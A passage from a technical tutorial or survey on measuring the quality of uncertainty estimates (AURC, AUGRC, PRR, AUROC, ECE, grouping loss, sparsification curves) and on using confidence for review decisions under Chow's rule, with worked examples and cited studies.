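The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over the coverage levels. A's AURC is 0.128. The best possible order of the same answers, with all three errors at the end, gives 0.065. A random order gives 0.30 on average, because the expected error rate among the accepted answers is 0.30 at every coverage. B's AURC also averages 0.30 if the system breaks ties at random.

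Even a perfect order cannot bring AURC to zero, because the system eventually has to accept its wrong answers. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, subtract the best possible value to get the excess AURC. For A it is 0.128 − 0.065 = 0.063, and for B it is 0.235. For large tests, they approximate the best value by r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), where r is the error rate. On 10,000 CIFAR-100 images with an error rate of 0.29, the exact value was 0.04802 and the approximation 0.04800. With A's ten answers, the approximation gives 0.050 instead of 0.065, so small tests need the exact sum.

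The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of accuracy, but it does so only in part. A later paper by Galil's group, *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), considers two predictors that each give all their answers the same confidence, so neither can detect its errors. One is 20% accurate and the other 80%. Their AURCs are 0.8 and 0.2, and their excess AURCs are about 0.32 and 0.18. The more accurate predictor still has the lower, and therefore better, excess AURC, although its confidences are just as uninformative.

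### How much should a confident error count?

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC puts too much weight on errors made at high confidence. If the most confident answer is wrong, the selective risk is 1 when the system accepts one answer, at least 1/2 when it accepts two, and at least 1/3 when it accepts three. In general, an error in position t among n answers adds

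(1/n) × (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/n)

to the AURC. With ten answers this is 0.293 for position 1, 0.085 for position 5 and 0.010 for position 10.

Because of this weighting, one ordering of the answers can have a better AUROC than another but a worse AURC. If A's three errors were in positions 1, 9 and 10, its AUROC would be 0.67, which is better than chance, but its AURC would be 0.324, which is worse than the 0.30 expected from a random order. If the errors were in positions 4, 5 and 6, its AUROC would be 0.43, which is worse than chance, but its AURC would be 0.259, which is better than a random order.

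Traub and colleagues propose replacing selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all answers, including the rejected ones. A's generalised risk is 0 up to 40% coverage, 0.1 from 50% to 70%, 0.2 at 80% and 90%, and 0.3 at full coverage. The area under this curve is the AUGRC. It is the average share of all answers that are wrong and that the system nevertheless accepts. When the only question is whether an answer is right or wrong, it follows from the AUROC and the accuracy:

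AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

For A, the first term is 4/21 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.04 and the second is ½ × 0.3² = 0.045, so the AUGRC is 0.085. The first term comes from errors that rank above correct answers, and would be zero if every correct answer ranked above every error. The second depends only on the error rate. B's AUGRC is 0.15, half its error rate, as for any score that contains no information about errors.

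We can also compute A's AUGRC by adding up the contribution of each error. If we join the points of the curve with straight lines, an error in position t adds (n − t + ½)/n². The errors in positions 5, 8 and 10 add 0.055, 0.025 and 0.005, for the same total of 0.085. A plain average over the ten coverage levels would give 0.10, but the difference shrinks as the test grows. An error in position 1 adds 0.095, which is less than twice as much as an error in position 5, whereas under AURC it adds about three and a half times as much.

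The choice between AUGRC and AURC affected results on real data. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and the top three differed between the measures on five of them. Both measures gave stable rankings across 500 random resamples of each test set, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. In one case on CIFAR-10, a method that was more accurate and ranked its predictions better by confidence had the worse AURC because of a few of its 446 errors. Those few images were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may amplify mistakes in the test data. However, *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) compared two related methods for rejecting doubtful predictions and reached the same conclusions with both measures.

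Weighting confident errors heavily is reasonable if the system will accept only its most confident answers, but then it is simpler to report the selective risk at the coverage it will use. AUGRC is the better summary when nobody has chosen a coverage yet.

### Text and numerical predictions

A translation or a summary can be partly right, and AUROC can't be applied to it unless someone chooses a cut-off between good and bad. The prediction–rejection ratio (PRR) avoids this by using the average quality of the outputs that remain after the system rejects the most uncertain ones. The benchmark study *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) defines it as

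PRR = (area for the score − area for random rejection) / (area for perfect rejection − area for random rejection)

Each area lies under a curve that plots average quality against the share of outputs rejected. A PRR of 1 means the score ranks outputs for rejection in the best possible order, and 0 means it does no better than chance. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) measures quality by accuracy for multiple-choice and mathematics questions, and by automatic quality scores for translations and summaries.

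When quality is binary (right or wrong), PRR is a rescaled AURC, so it also gives heavy weight to confident errors when computed over the whole curve. PRR is (0.30 − 0.128) / (0.30 − 0.065) = 0.73 for A and 0 for B.

Many studies use only part of the curve. *Efficient Hallucination Detection* stops at 50% rejection because rejecting more than half of the outputs is rarely practical. *ReDAct* (2026), a paper on language model agents, also stops at 50%. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) stops at 10% on one dataset and 30% on another, to reflect how common hallucinations were in each. The cut-off can change the result considerably. A's PRR falls from 0.73 to 0.45 with a 50% cut-off, which leaves out the coverage levels at which A makes no errors. PRR values from different papers are comparable only if they use the same cut-off.

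For numerical predictions, the corresponding tool is the sparsification curve. The tester gradually removes the most uncertain predictions and plots the average error of those that remain. The tester then plots a second curve, removing the predictions with the largest actual errors first. The gap between the two curves measures how far the uncertainty score's ranking is from the best possible ranking.

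Suppose four predictions have errors of 8, 4, 2 and 2, with an average of 4. If the uncertainty score is highest on the prediction with the error of 4 and second highest on the one with the error of 8, removing the highest-scored prediction leaves the average at 4, and removing the next lowers it to 2. The best order would lower it to 2.7 and then to 2. The gap between the two curves is in the units of the prediction, so testers often divide both curves by the average error over all predictions before they compare datasets. Some gap will remain even if the score exactly reflects how noisy each quantity is, because chance will make some errors small where the noise is large.

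### Comparing predictors that make different errors

A predictor with a higher AUROC is not necessarily better. Suppose predictor C gives the same answers as A with the same confidences, except that C also gets answer 9 wrong. C is never right where A is wrong, and its selective risk is not lower than A's at any coverage, so there is no reason to choose C over A.

| Predictor | Accuracy | AUROC (higher is better) | Precision–recall area (higher is better) | Excess AURC (lower is better) | AURC (lower is better) | AUGRC (lower is better) |
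|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.063 | 0.128 | 0.085 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.037 | 0.149 | 0.100 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.235 | 0.300 | 0.150 |

C has a better AUROC, precision–recall area and excess AURC than A, even though it makes more errors. Its extra errors have low confidence, so they are easy to detect and raise its average detection performance. A is better only on AURC and AUGRC, because these also depend on the error rate.

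Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the effect on a real image network in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*. They took the network's 10,000 predictions on CIFAR-10 and turned the 300 least confident correct ones into errors. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.3%, yet AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981 and the precision–recall area from 0.43 to 0.92. AURC worsened, as it should. Turning just 20 predictions into errors raised the precision–recall area from 0.43 to 0.52. They warn that judging methods by AUROC or precision–recall area alone could reward developers for making a network less accurate.

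*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the areas should not be compared directly between models, because each model's errors create a different detection problem. This objection does not apply to detecting unfamiliar inputs, such as photographs given to a network trained on digits, because whether an input is unfamiliar does not depend on the model's answer.

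Galil and colleagues nevertheless used AUROC to compare their 484 classifiers. They wanted to learn which designs and training methods are best at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, and a measure that includes accuracy would also have rewarded models for being more accurate. Over the whole collection, AUROC had almost no correlation with accuracy, so less accurate models don't generally have higher AUROCs. Within families of similar models, however, the correlations were strong, some positive and some negative. These results don't remove Ashukha and colleagues' objection to comparing two particular models, because one model's errors may be easier to detect, and this may account for the whole difference in AUROC.

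The right measure depends on whether the predictor stays fixed. When several uncertainty scores are compared on one predictor, they all have the same errors to detect, so AUROC is a fair comparison. When choosing between different predictors, the measure should combine accuracy with how well uncertainty ranks wrong answers above right ones, because avoiding an error is at least as good as detecting it. Comparisons of uncertainty methods are often comparisons of different predictors, because ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout average several predictions, which changes some of the answers as well as the uncertainty.

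*Asymmetric Duos* (2025) points out that when a combined measure such as AURC improves, a developer can't tell whether the predictor became more accurate or its uncertainty became more informative. Reporting accuracy and AUROC next to AURC or AUGRC resolves this.

*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that AURC also cannot reveal when two risk–coverage curves cross, meaning that each predictor is better over part of the coverage range. Galil and colleagues give an example from ImageNet, in which EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher overall accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM but did not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%. A user who needs 95% accuracy and can send half the cases to a person should therefore choose ViT-B/32-SAM, despite its worse AURC. That user can compare classifiers directly by the highest coverage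 at which each meets the accuracy requirement.

### Current practice

Recent studies usually report several of these measures, but their reasons for doing so are not always correct. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) found that the most accurate of four baseline methods had an AUROC of only 0.584 for detecting its own errors, while the study's own method averaged 0.923. It also reports excess AURC, on the grounds that AUROC can be misleadingly high for more accurate methods and that excess AURC measures only how well the uncertainty estimates order the answers. Ding and colleagues' experiment shows that AUROC can also be misleadingly high for less accurate methods, and the example of the two constant predictors shows that excess AURC still depends on accuracy.

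In *Walking Through Uncertainty*, Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026) tested language models that answer questions about audio recordings. They report AUROC, the accuracy without any rejection, and the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected. The accuracy without rejection lets readers see how much of that area comes from the model's answers and how much from its uncertainty estimates. On general audio questions, scores based on the meaning of sampled answers usually detected errors better than scores based on token probabilities.

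Jebeli and colleagues report AURC, the risk at 90% coverage, and the coverage at 5% risk. For glaucoma, one model's AURC was 0.078 with the largest class probability as the score. It fell to 0.042 when the researchers averaged predictions over 20 altered versions of each photograph and used the spread of those predictions as the score. But averaging also changed the model's predictions and improved their Brier score from 0.129 to 0.095, so the lower AURC alone doesn't establish that the spread detects errors better.

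*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) uses AUGRC as its main measure for image classifiers under adversarial attack, meaning small changes to an image designed to cause errors. With one training set-up, the two existing methods with the highest accuracy under attack had comparatively poor AUGRCs. Higher accuracy alone would have given them lower (better) AUGRCs, so their confidence scores must have been bad enough at ranking right answers above wrong ones to outweigh that benefit.

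As with recalibration, developers who fit an uncertainty score to known errors need to test it on different cases. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) combined several signals into one score for detecting a classifier's errors. The researchers fitted the combination on a random 3,080 of the test patients and measured AUROC and AURC on the other 3,081. They then repeated the measurement on patients from other hospitals, where the images and the classifier's errors could differ.

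## Why good calibration and good error detection can come apart

Calibration depends on how high the confidences are, while error detection depends on their order. Suppose we divide each of predictor A's confidences by ten, so that they run from 0.099 to 0.090. With all ten answers in one bin, the ECE rises from 0.245 to 0.61. If we instead subtract 0.245 from each confidence, the ECE falls to 0. The AUROC stays at 0.81 in both cases because the answers keep the same order.

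The same is true of any strictly increasing change, which keeps every higher confidence above every lower one. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of language models in African languages, notes that such a change, however complex, does not affect AUROC or excess AURC.

Conversely, a predictor that gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, as B does, has an ECE of 0, but its confidence scores can't be used to distinguish correct answers from errors.

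### Three sets of confidences for the same answers

The table compares A and B with recalibrated A, which gives A's top four answers a confidence of 1.0 and the other six 0.5.

| Predictor | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.245 | 0.81 | 0.258 |
| B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| Recalibrated A | 0 | 0.79 | 0.150 |

(A's ECE is for a single bin.)

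B has a better ECE and Brier score than A, but A has a better AUROC. Recalibrated A has the best Brier score of the three because it keeps nearly all of A's ranking while avoiding A's heavy penalty for confident errors.

The fall in AUROC from 0.81 to 0.79 comes from ties. The six answers that now share a confidence of 0.5 include three errors and three correct answers, which form nine pairs. A ordered five of those pairs correctly. Each tie counts as half, so the nine pairs now contribute 4.5 instead of 5, and the total falls from 17 to 16.5 out of 21. Spreading the six confidences between 0.495 and 0.505 in their original order would have kept the AUROC at 0.81 and the ECE almost 0.

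ECE does not distinguish B from recalibrated A, and AUROC barely distinguishes A from recalibrated A. The Brier score separates all three, but it doesn't show that A scores worse than B because of its overall confidence level, even though A ranks its answers better. *Truth in Contrast* (2026), which tests confidences derived from language models' probabilities, therefore interprets ECE together with the Brier score and AUROC. It also includes a method that outputs only hard decisions, with no intermediate confidences, so its ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate. If we gave each of the ten answers a confidence of 1, both would be 0.30.

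### Grouping loss

B's confidence of 0.70 is right on average, but it may be too low for some answers and too high for others. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to everyone in a group. 60% of the group have cancer, but it could be that everyone in one half has it and only 20% of the other half do.

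The grouping loss measures this variation in the true probability among cases that share a confidence. It is one of three parts of the expected Brier score:

expected Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Murphy called the calibration loss "reliability". The grouping loss is the average squared gap between each case's true probability and the accuracy of all the cases with the same confidence. The irreducible loss would remain even if the predictor reported every case's true probability. In the cancer example, the calibration loss is 0. The true probability in each half differs from 0.6 by 0.4, so the grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16. The irreducible loss is 0.08, the average of the outcome's variance in the two halves, which is 0 in the half where the outcome is certain and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in the other. The three losses add up to 0.24.

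If the four answers at the top of A's ranking were certain to be right and the other six each had an even chance, the same calculation would give B a grouping loss of 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06. This equals the difference between B's Brier score of 0.210 and recalibrated A's 0.150.

Recalibration can't reduce the grouping loss, because it gives every case in a group the same new confidence and so can't split the group. If two groups get the same new confidence, they merge, and the grouping loss either rises or stays the same. Reducing the loss requires new information about the cases.

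The true probability of a single case is unknown, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They take cases with similar confidence and use half of the data to divide them into regions, based on the network's internal representation of each input. They then measure the accuracy of each region on the other half. If a group with a confidence of 0.7 splits into equal regions with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss is at least 0.01. Variation within the regions would increase the loss. The estimate also needs corrections for chance differences between regions and for the variation that binning creates.

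They applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Recalibrating one of them, ConvNeXt, brought its average confidence into line with its accuracy, but it remained strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others. The researchers found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss on five topics absent from its fine-tuning data, but the researchers found none on the five topics it had learned. The method gives only a lower bound, so it may have missed some variation on the familiar data.

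Giving every answer the same confidence is sometimes correct. If each of B's answers really had a 70% chance of being right, its grouping loss would be 0 and no score could predict better than chance which answers were wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 can therefore mean either that the score misses available information about which answers are wrong or that no such information exists.

### Training for calibration can weaken error detection

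Some training methods improve calibration but make confidence scores worse at ranking correct predictions above errors. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) compares standard training with five methods that earlier work had found to improve calibration. Label smoothing sets the training target for the correct class slightly below 1 and shares the remainder among the other classes. Mixup trains on blends of two images with blended labels. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies correctly with high confidence. CS-KD penalises differences between predictions for images of the same class, and an L1 penalty discourages large logits.

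The researchers trained four network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a fifth on ImageNet. They confirmed that the methods improved calibration. On CIFAR-10, for example, mixup reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 4.14% to 2.97%, and focal loss reduced it to 1.60%. But error detection generally got worse. These are the results for the same network design, averaged over three training runs:

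| Training method | AUROC on CIFAR-10 | AURC on CIFAR-10 | AUROC on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.908 | 0.0099 | 0.850 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.0107 | 0.842 |
| L1 penalty | 0.872 | 0.0142 | 0.827 |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 0.0151 | 0.840 |
| CS-KD | 0.859 | 0.0180 | 0.840 |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 0.0245 | 0.829 |

A larger improvement in calibration does not necessarily mean a larger loss in error detection. On CIFAR-10, focal loss reduced expected calibration error (ECE) more than mixup did, but it left AUROC for error detection almost unchanged, while mixup lowered AUROC by four points.

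Each training method changes a network's answers as well as its confidence, so accuracy can also affect these comparisons. For label smoothing on CIFAR-10, the AURC more than doubled because the ranking got worse. The difference between AURC and excess AURC depends only on the error rate, and it implies an error rate of about 6% with and without label smoothing. Accuracy does matter in some of the other comparisons. On CIFAR-100, mixup improved another network's AURC from 0.0520 to 0.0505 because the network made fewer errors, even though its ranking got worse and its excess AURC rose from 0.0302 to 0.0320.

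Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to how these methods reduce overconfidence. The methods lower confidence on all images, including those that the network classifies correctly, so the confidences of right and wrong answers overlap more, which harms error detection. Mixup and label smoothing improved the overall ECE but made it worse among correct answers. This increase is weak evidence on its own, because any reduction in confidence raises the ECE of a set of answers that are all correct, even if their ranking by confidence stays the same. The researchers suggest that the methods erase information about how hard each image is, so that easy and hard images end up with similar confidences.

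A perfect ECE and a perfect AUROC also have different requirements. ECE is 0 when the proportion of right answers at each confidence level equals that level, such as eight right for every two wrong at 0.8. AUROC is 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong answer, so no confidence level can contain both.

Temperature scaling, which adjusts the network only after training, had little effect on error detection. It made detection slightly worse when the temperature was fitted on held-out data, and only negligibly better even when it was fitted on the test set itself. A small effect is expected because temperature scaling nearly preserves the order of the confidence scores, although it improved error detection for most of Galil and colleagues' classifiers.

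### Improving both together

Zhu and colleagues emphasise that better calibration need not worsen error detection. Their method looks for a flat minimum, a setting of the network's weights where small changes barely affect its training loss. It combines two existing techniques, one that averages the weights from many points in training and one that trains the network to perform well even when its weights are slightly disturbed. With the 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, the combination reduced ECE from 4.14% to 0.50% and raised AUROC from 0.908 to 0.938. On CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 15.7% to 3.4% and AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.872. However, the two measures did not always improve together. With another network on CIFAR-100, weight averaging alone raised AUROC from 0.878 to 0.892 but also raised ECE slightly, from 7.2% to 7.6%.

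Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, reply that a suitable form of recalibration can also help. They found that many recent image classifiers were underconfident, so methods that lower confidence can make their calibration worse. Even an overconfident network can be underconfident on some classes. Their method therefore gives each class its own temperature, depending on whether the network is over- or underconfident on that class. Because the adjustment differs between classes, it can change how the answers rank by confidence.

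They tested the method on a network that classified small images into 200 classes and sent its most uncertain predictions to an expert. Their method reduced ECE from 3.77% to 1.05%. Only their method and ordinary temperature scaling made the remaining predictions more accurate than the original network's. Label smoothing reduced ECE to 3.07% and had the highest accuracy when the network answered everything, but it fell behind after the network referred just 5% of the images. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' findings on label smoothing, so the two papers differ mainly in how far they generalise from the evidence.

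### Evidence from language models

Language models can also have a useful order and a poor level, as in the conjecture study by Khaitan and colleagues.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates stated confidence and agreement among sampled answers by AUROC instead of ECE or the Brier score. Stated confidence is often on the wrong scale, and agreement can take only a few values. With five samples, for example, the share of the most common answer can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. A signal's scale doesn't affect its AUROC, but the ties created by having so few values do.

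*Calibrated?* (2026) examines what happens when medical questions mention a patient's sexual orientation or religion, although neither affects the correct answer. When the question identified the patient as gay, the AUROC of OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical language model, fell by 3.2 points. Adding a religious identity increased the drop to as much as 3.7 points. Llama-3.1-70B's AUROC fell less. The added details also worsened both models' calibration. The paper warns that a model can keep or even improve its ranking while its probabilities become miscalibrated, so a stable AUROC would not have ruled out worse calibration.

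The mix of questions can also affect AUROC. Errors are easier to detect in a test that combines very easy questions with nearly impossible ones than in one where all the questions are moderately hard. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* therefore sorts questions into ten groups by their difficulty in English, computes AUROC within each group for English and for the African languages, and averages the results. Any remaining difference is then less likely to reflect a different mix of easy and hard questions.

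### When counting errors misses a loss of confidence

Risk–coverage curves usually count each prediction as right or wrong, so they can miss changes in the probabilities. *ShadowTransfer* (Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri, 2026) studied networks that label each pixel of an aerial photograph as shadow or background. It trained networks on images from two of three US cities, tested them on the third, and compared them with networks trained on images from the test city.

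The transferred networks' AURC on true shadow pixels was higher by an average of 0.136 across 63 combinations of network, training method and city. When cross-entropy (the logarithmic score) replaced the count of errors, the gap grew to 0.315, 2.3 times as large. If a network's probability for a true shadow pixel drops from 0.99 to 0.55, the pixel still counts as right, but its cross-entropy rises from 0.01 to 0.60.

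Mittal and colleagues conclude that testers who only count errors see less than half of the loss in calibration. That fraction should not be taken literally, because error rates and cross-entropy have different units. With logarithms to base 2 instead of base e, the gap in cross-entropy would be 0.454, or 3.3 times the gap in error rates.

The error-count measure also gives no information about ranking on these pixels. The confidence is the probability of shadow, and a two-class network labels a true shadow pixel correctly when that probability is above one half. Every correct pixel therefore ranks above every wrong one, so the AURC depends only on how many shadow pixels the network misses.

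ECE provides more direct evidence of miscalibration. It rose by 0.064 on pixels that the networks labelled as shadow and hardly changed on those they labelled as background. The researchers then tried temperature scaling, fitting the temperature on the training cities, the only labelled data a user would have. This did not reliably improve the results in the new city, and it made them worse in 26 of the 63 combinations.

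### Where measures for numerical predictions disagree

The same conflict arises when a system predicts quantities. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (Xiong, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues, 2024) compared four measures on artificial data with a known true distribution.

The area under the sparsification error (AUSE) is the area between the two sparsification curves, divided by the average error. Like Spearman's rank correlation between uncertainty and error, it tests how well the uncertainty estimates rank predictions by their error. The calibration error measures whether the right share of true values falls below each predicted percentile. For example, 30% of true values should fall below their predicted 30th percentile. The negative log-likelihood is the logarithmic score for a predicted distribution.

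The researchers tested an ensemble, which predicted a single bell-shaped distribution, and an energy-based model, which could predict distributions of any shape. They also scored the true distribution. On data whose noise varied with the input, the measures largely agreed. On the other three datasets they did not (lower is better throughout):

| Data | Predictor | AUSE | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood |
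|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | Ensemble | 0.592 | 0.0023 | −0.88 |
| | Energy-based model | 0.571 | 0.0032 | −0.86 |
| | True distribution | 0.592 | 0.0003 | −0.90 |
| Two branches | Ensemble | 0.007 | 0.0229 | 0.81 |
| | Energy-based model | 0.582 | 0.0018 | −0.65 |
| | True distribution | 0.518 | 0.0001 | −0.79 |
| Gap in the training data | Ensemble | 0.602 | 0.0145 | 36.4 |
| | Energy-based model | 1.389 | 0.0298 | 31.2 |
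| | True distribution | 0.545 | 0.0001 | −1.59 |

When the noise is constant, the true uncertainty is the same everywhere, so it can't be used to rank predictions by their likely error. The energy-based model gets a slightly better AUSE score than the true distribution, although no model can describe the data better than the distribution that generated them.

The measures disagreed most on the two-branch data, where each true value lay near one of two curves with equal probability. The ensemble predicted the midpoint between the curves, where there was often no data. Its error was always about half the distance between them, and its predicted variance followed that distance closely. Its AUSE was therefore almost perfect, even though its predicted distribution was wrong, as the other two measures showed. The energy-based model learned both curves and predicted a value on one of them. Its error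 was small or large depending on which curve the true value happened to follow, so no uncertainty estimate could have ranked its errors well.

Both models, an ensemble and an energy-based model, failed where the training data had a gap. The ensemble scored better on AUSE and calibration error, but the energy-based model scored better on negative log-likelihood. The two predicted distributions looked almost the same, yet one had more than twice the AUSE of the other, so the researchers questioned how stable AUSE is under small changes to a model.

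Spearman's correlation converged to zero on the data with varying noise as the test set grew, even though the noise level was predictable. Xiong and colleagues advise against it and recommend AUSE instead. They found calibration error the most stable of the four metrics, and all four stabilized with about a thousand test cases.

The choice between the remaining measures depends on the task. A car heading for a wall has to steer left or right, and averaging the two would send it into the wall, so the predicted distribution needs the right shape. A car following a road in poor visibility may do better to keep straight and report high uncertainty, so AUSE suits that task better.

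## Which measure a decision needs

A user who doubts an answer can often pay for a check, such as a second doctor's opinion or an hour of an engineer's time. Accepting an answer with a confidence of p has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of an error. If reviewers catch and correct every error, reviewing the answer costs only the price of the review. It is therefore cheaper to review whenever

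(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of a review

This is Chow's rule, which Chow described in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

### Setting a threshold on confidence

Suppose an error costs 10 and a review costs 2. Reviewing then pays when the chance of an error is above 0.2, so the user should review every answer with a confidence below 0.80. For the ten answers in our example, the rule has these results:

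| Predictor | Answers reviewed | Errors accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 30 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| A after temperature scaling | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| Recalibrated A | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Perfect knowledge | 3 | 0 | 6 |

A ranks its answers well, but it costs the most because none of its confidences is below 0.80. B's confidence of 0.70 matches its average accuracy, so a user who knows nothing else does best to review every answer. Temperature scaling lowers A's confidences, leaving only the first answer above 0.80.

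Under Chow's rule, the decision depends only on whether a confidence is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Miscalibration that doesn't move a confidence across the threshold is therefore harmless. If a predictor gave A's top four answers a confidence of 0.85 and the other six 0.70, its ECE would be 0.18, but its cost would be 12, the same as recalibrated A's and lower than the 20 for B, which has an ECE of 0.

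Errors that do move confidences across the threshold are more serious. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. It proposes a separate threshold for each class.

The threshold also depends on how good the reviewers are. If they catch only 60% of errors, a review is worthwhile when (1 − p) × 0.6 × 10 is more than 2, so the threshold falls to 0.67. B's answers are then no longer worth reviewing. Reviewing all ten would cost 20 and leave an expected 1.2 errors, which add 12 for a total of 32, while accepting them all would cost 30.

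If some errors cause larger losses than others, the predictor needs to be calibrated separately on each group of cases with the same stakes. Höltgen proves that the expected total loss then equals the actual total loss. Suppose each error causes a loss of 10 in B's first five answers and 100 in its last five. B's confidences imply 1.5 errors in each half, for an expected loss of 165. The actual loss is 210, because the first half contains one error and the second contains two.

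### Working with a fixed number of reviews

Many organisations have a fixed number of reviewers rather than a price per review. If the user can review only three of the ten answers, they can use A's ranking to pick answers 8, 9 and 10, which include two of the three errors. With B, the user has to choose at random and catches 0.9 errors on average.

Recalibrated A did best under Chow's rule, but it does worse than A here because six of its answers are tied. Unless the user breaks the ties with A's original confidences, they have to choose three of the six at random, which catches 1.5 errors on average.

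Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare three goals: minimising total cost, accepting as many cases as possible at a given error rate, and minimising the error rate at a given coverage. They prove that the best strategy for all three is to accept the cases with the lowest risk, up to some threshold. Any score that ranks the cases correctly by risk is therefore enough, provided the user can find the threshold. When the goal is to minimise cost, the user can calculate the threshold from the costs alone, but only if the scores are true probabilities.

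A user can also find the threshold by trying several on held-out data and keeping the one with the lowest cost. For A, any threshold between 0.95 and 0.96 sends the last six answers to review and costs 12, without recalibration. But the user has to repeat the search whenever the costs change, while a user with calibrated probabilities can calculate the new threshold directly. CAWCR's *Cost/loss model and the relative value*, a guide to forecast evaluation, warns that a tuned threshold may lose value if conditions change or if the sample used to choose it was too small. Recalibration has the same weakness because it also relies on past data.

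*Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues, 2026) tested Monte Carlo dropout on brain scans. The uncertainty estimates helped detect errors across the tasks, but calibration depended on the dropout rate, the share of the network's units that each pass switches off. A hospital that applies Chow's rule to the stated probabilities would need to choose that rate carefully, while one that reviews the twenty most uncertain scans each day would mainly need to check how well the estimates rank the scans.

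### How much is a predictor worth to its user?

Meteorologists use a similar cost model, in which a user either pays for protection, such as gritting a road, or risks a larger loss. Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, used it to assess the forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Relative value compares a forecast with the best policy available without one:

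relative value = (cost of the cheaper fixed policy − cost with the predictor) / (cost of the cheaper fixed policy − cost with perfect knowledge)

In our example, the fixed policies are to review every answer, which costs 20, and to review none, which costs 30. Perfect knowledge would save 14 compared with reviewing everything. Recalibrated A saves 8, so its relative value is 8/14 = 0.57. B saves nothing, so its value is 0. Without recalibration, A costs 10 more than reviewing everything, so its value is −10/14 = −0.71, and a user would do better to ignore its confidences.

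These values depend on the costs. If a review cost 4 instead of 2, the threshold would be 0.60. Both A and B would accept everything, cost 30 and have a relative value of 0. Recalibrated A would cost 24 and have a relative value of 0.33. A's overconfidence would not make it worse than B, because accepting everything would be the fixed policy with the lower cost.

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* gives an example from five-day rain forecasts. For users whose protection cost about 0.3 times the possible loss, a single yes-or-no forecast had up to 40% of the value of a perfect one. It had no value for users whose protection cost less than 0.2 or more than 0.6 times the loss. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each could choose how likely rain had to be before they took protection.

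The same work explains why the Brier score and AUROC can give different impressions of a forecast's usefulness. The Brier skill score, which measures improvement over always forecasting the average frequency, equals the overall value to users whose cost ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For heavy rain, which occurred in about 2% of cases, this score was only 0.06. AUROC, rescaled so that chance is 0, was 0.65, close to the highest value any user could get, which was about 0.6. Most of the benefit went to users with low cost ratios. Such users may be common. Studies that Richardson cites put the ratio at 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter.

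Medical researchers use a related measure, net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced for prediction models. The threshold is the lowest probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment, and it implies how many unnecessary treatments the patient would accept for one necessary treatment:

net benefit = true positives / n − false positives / n × threshold / (1 − threshold)

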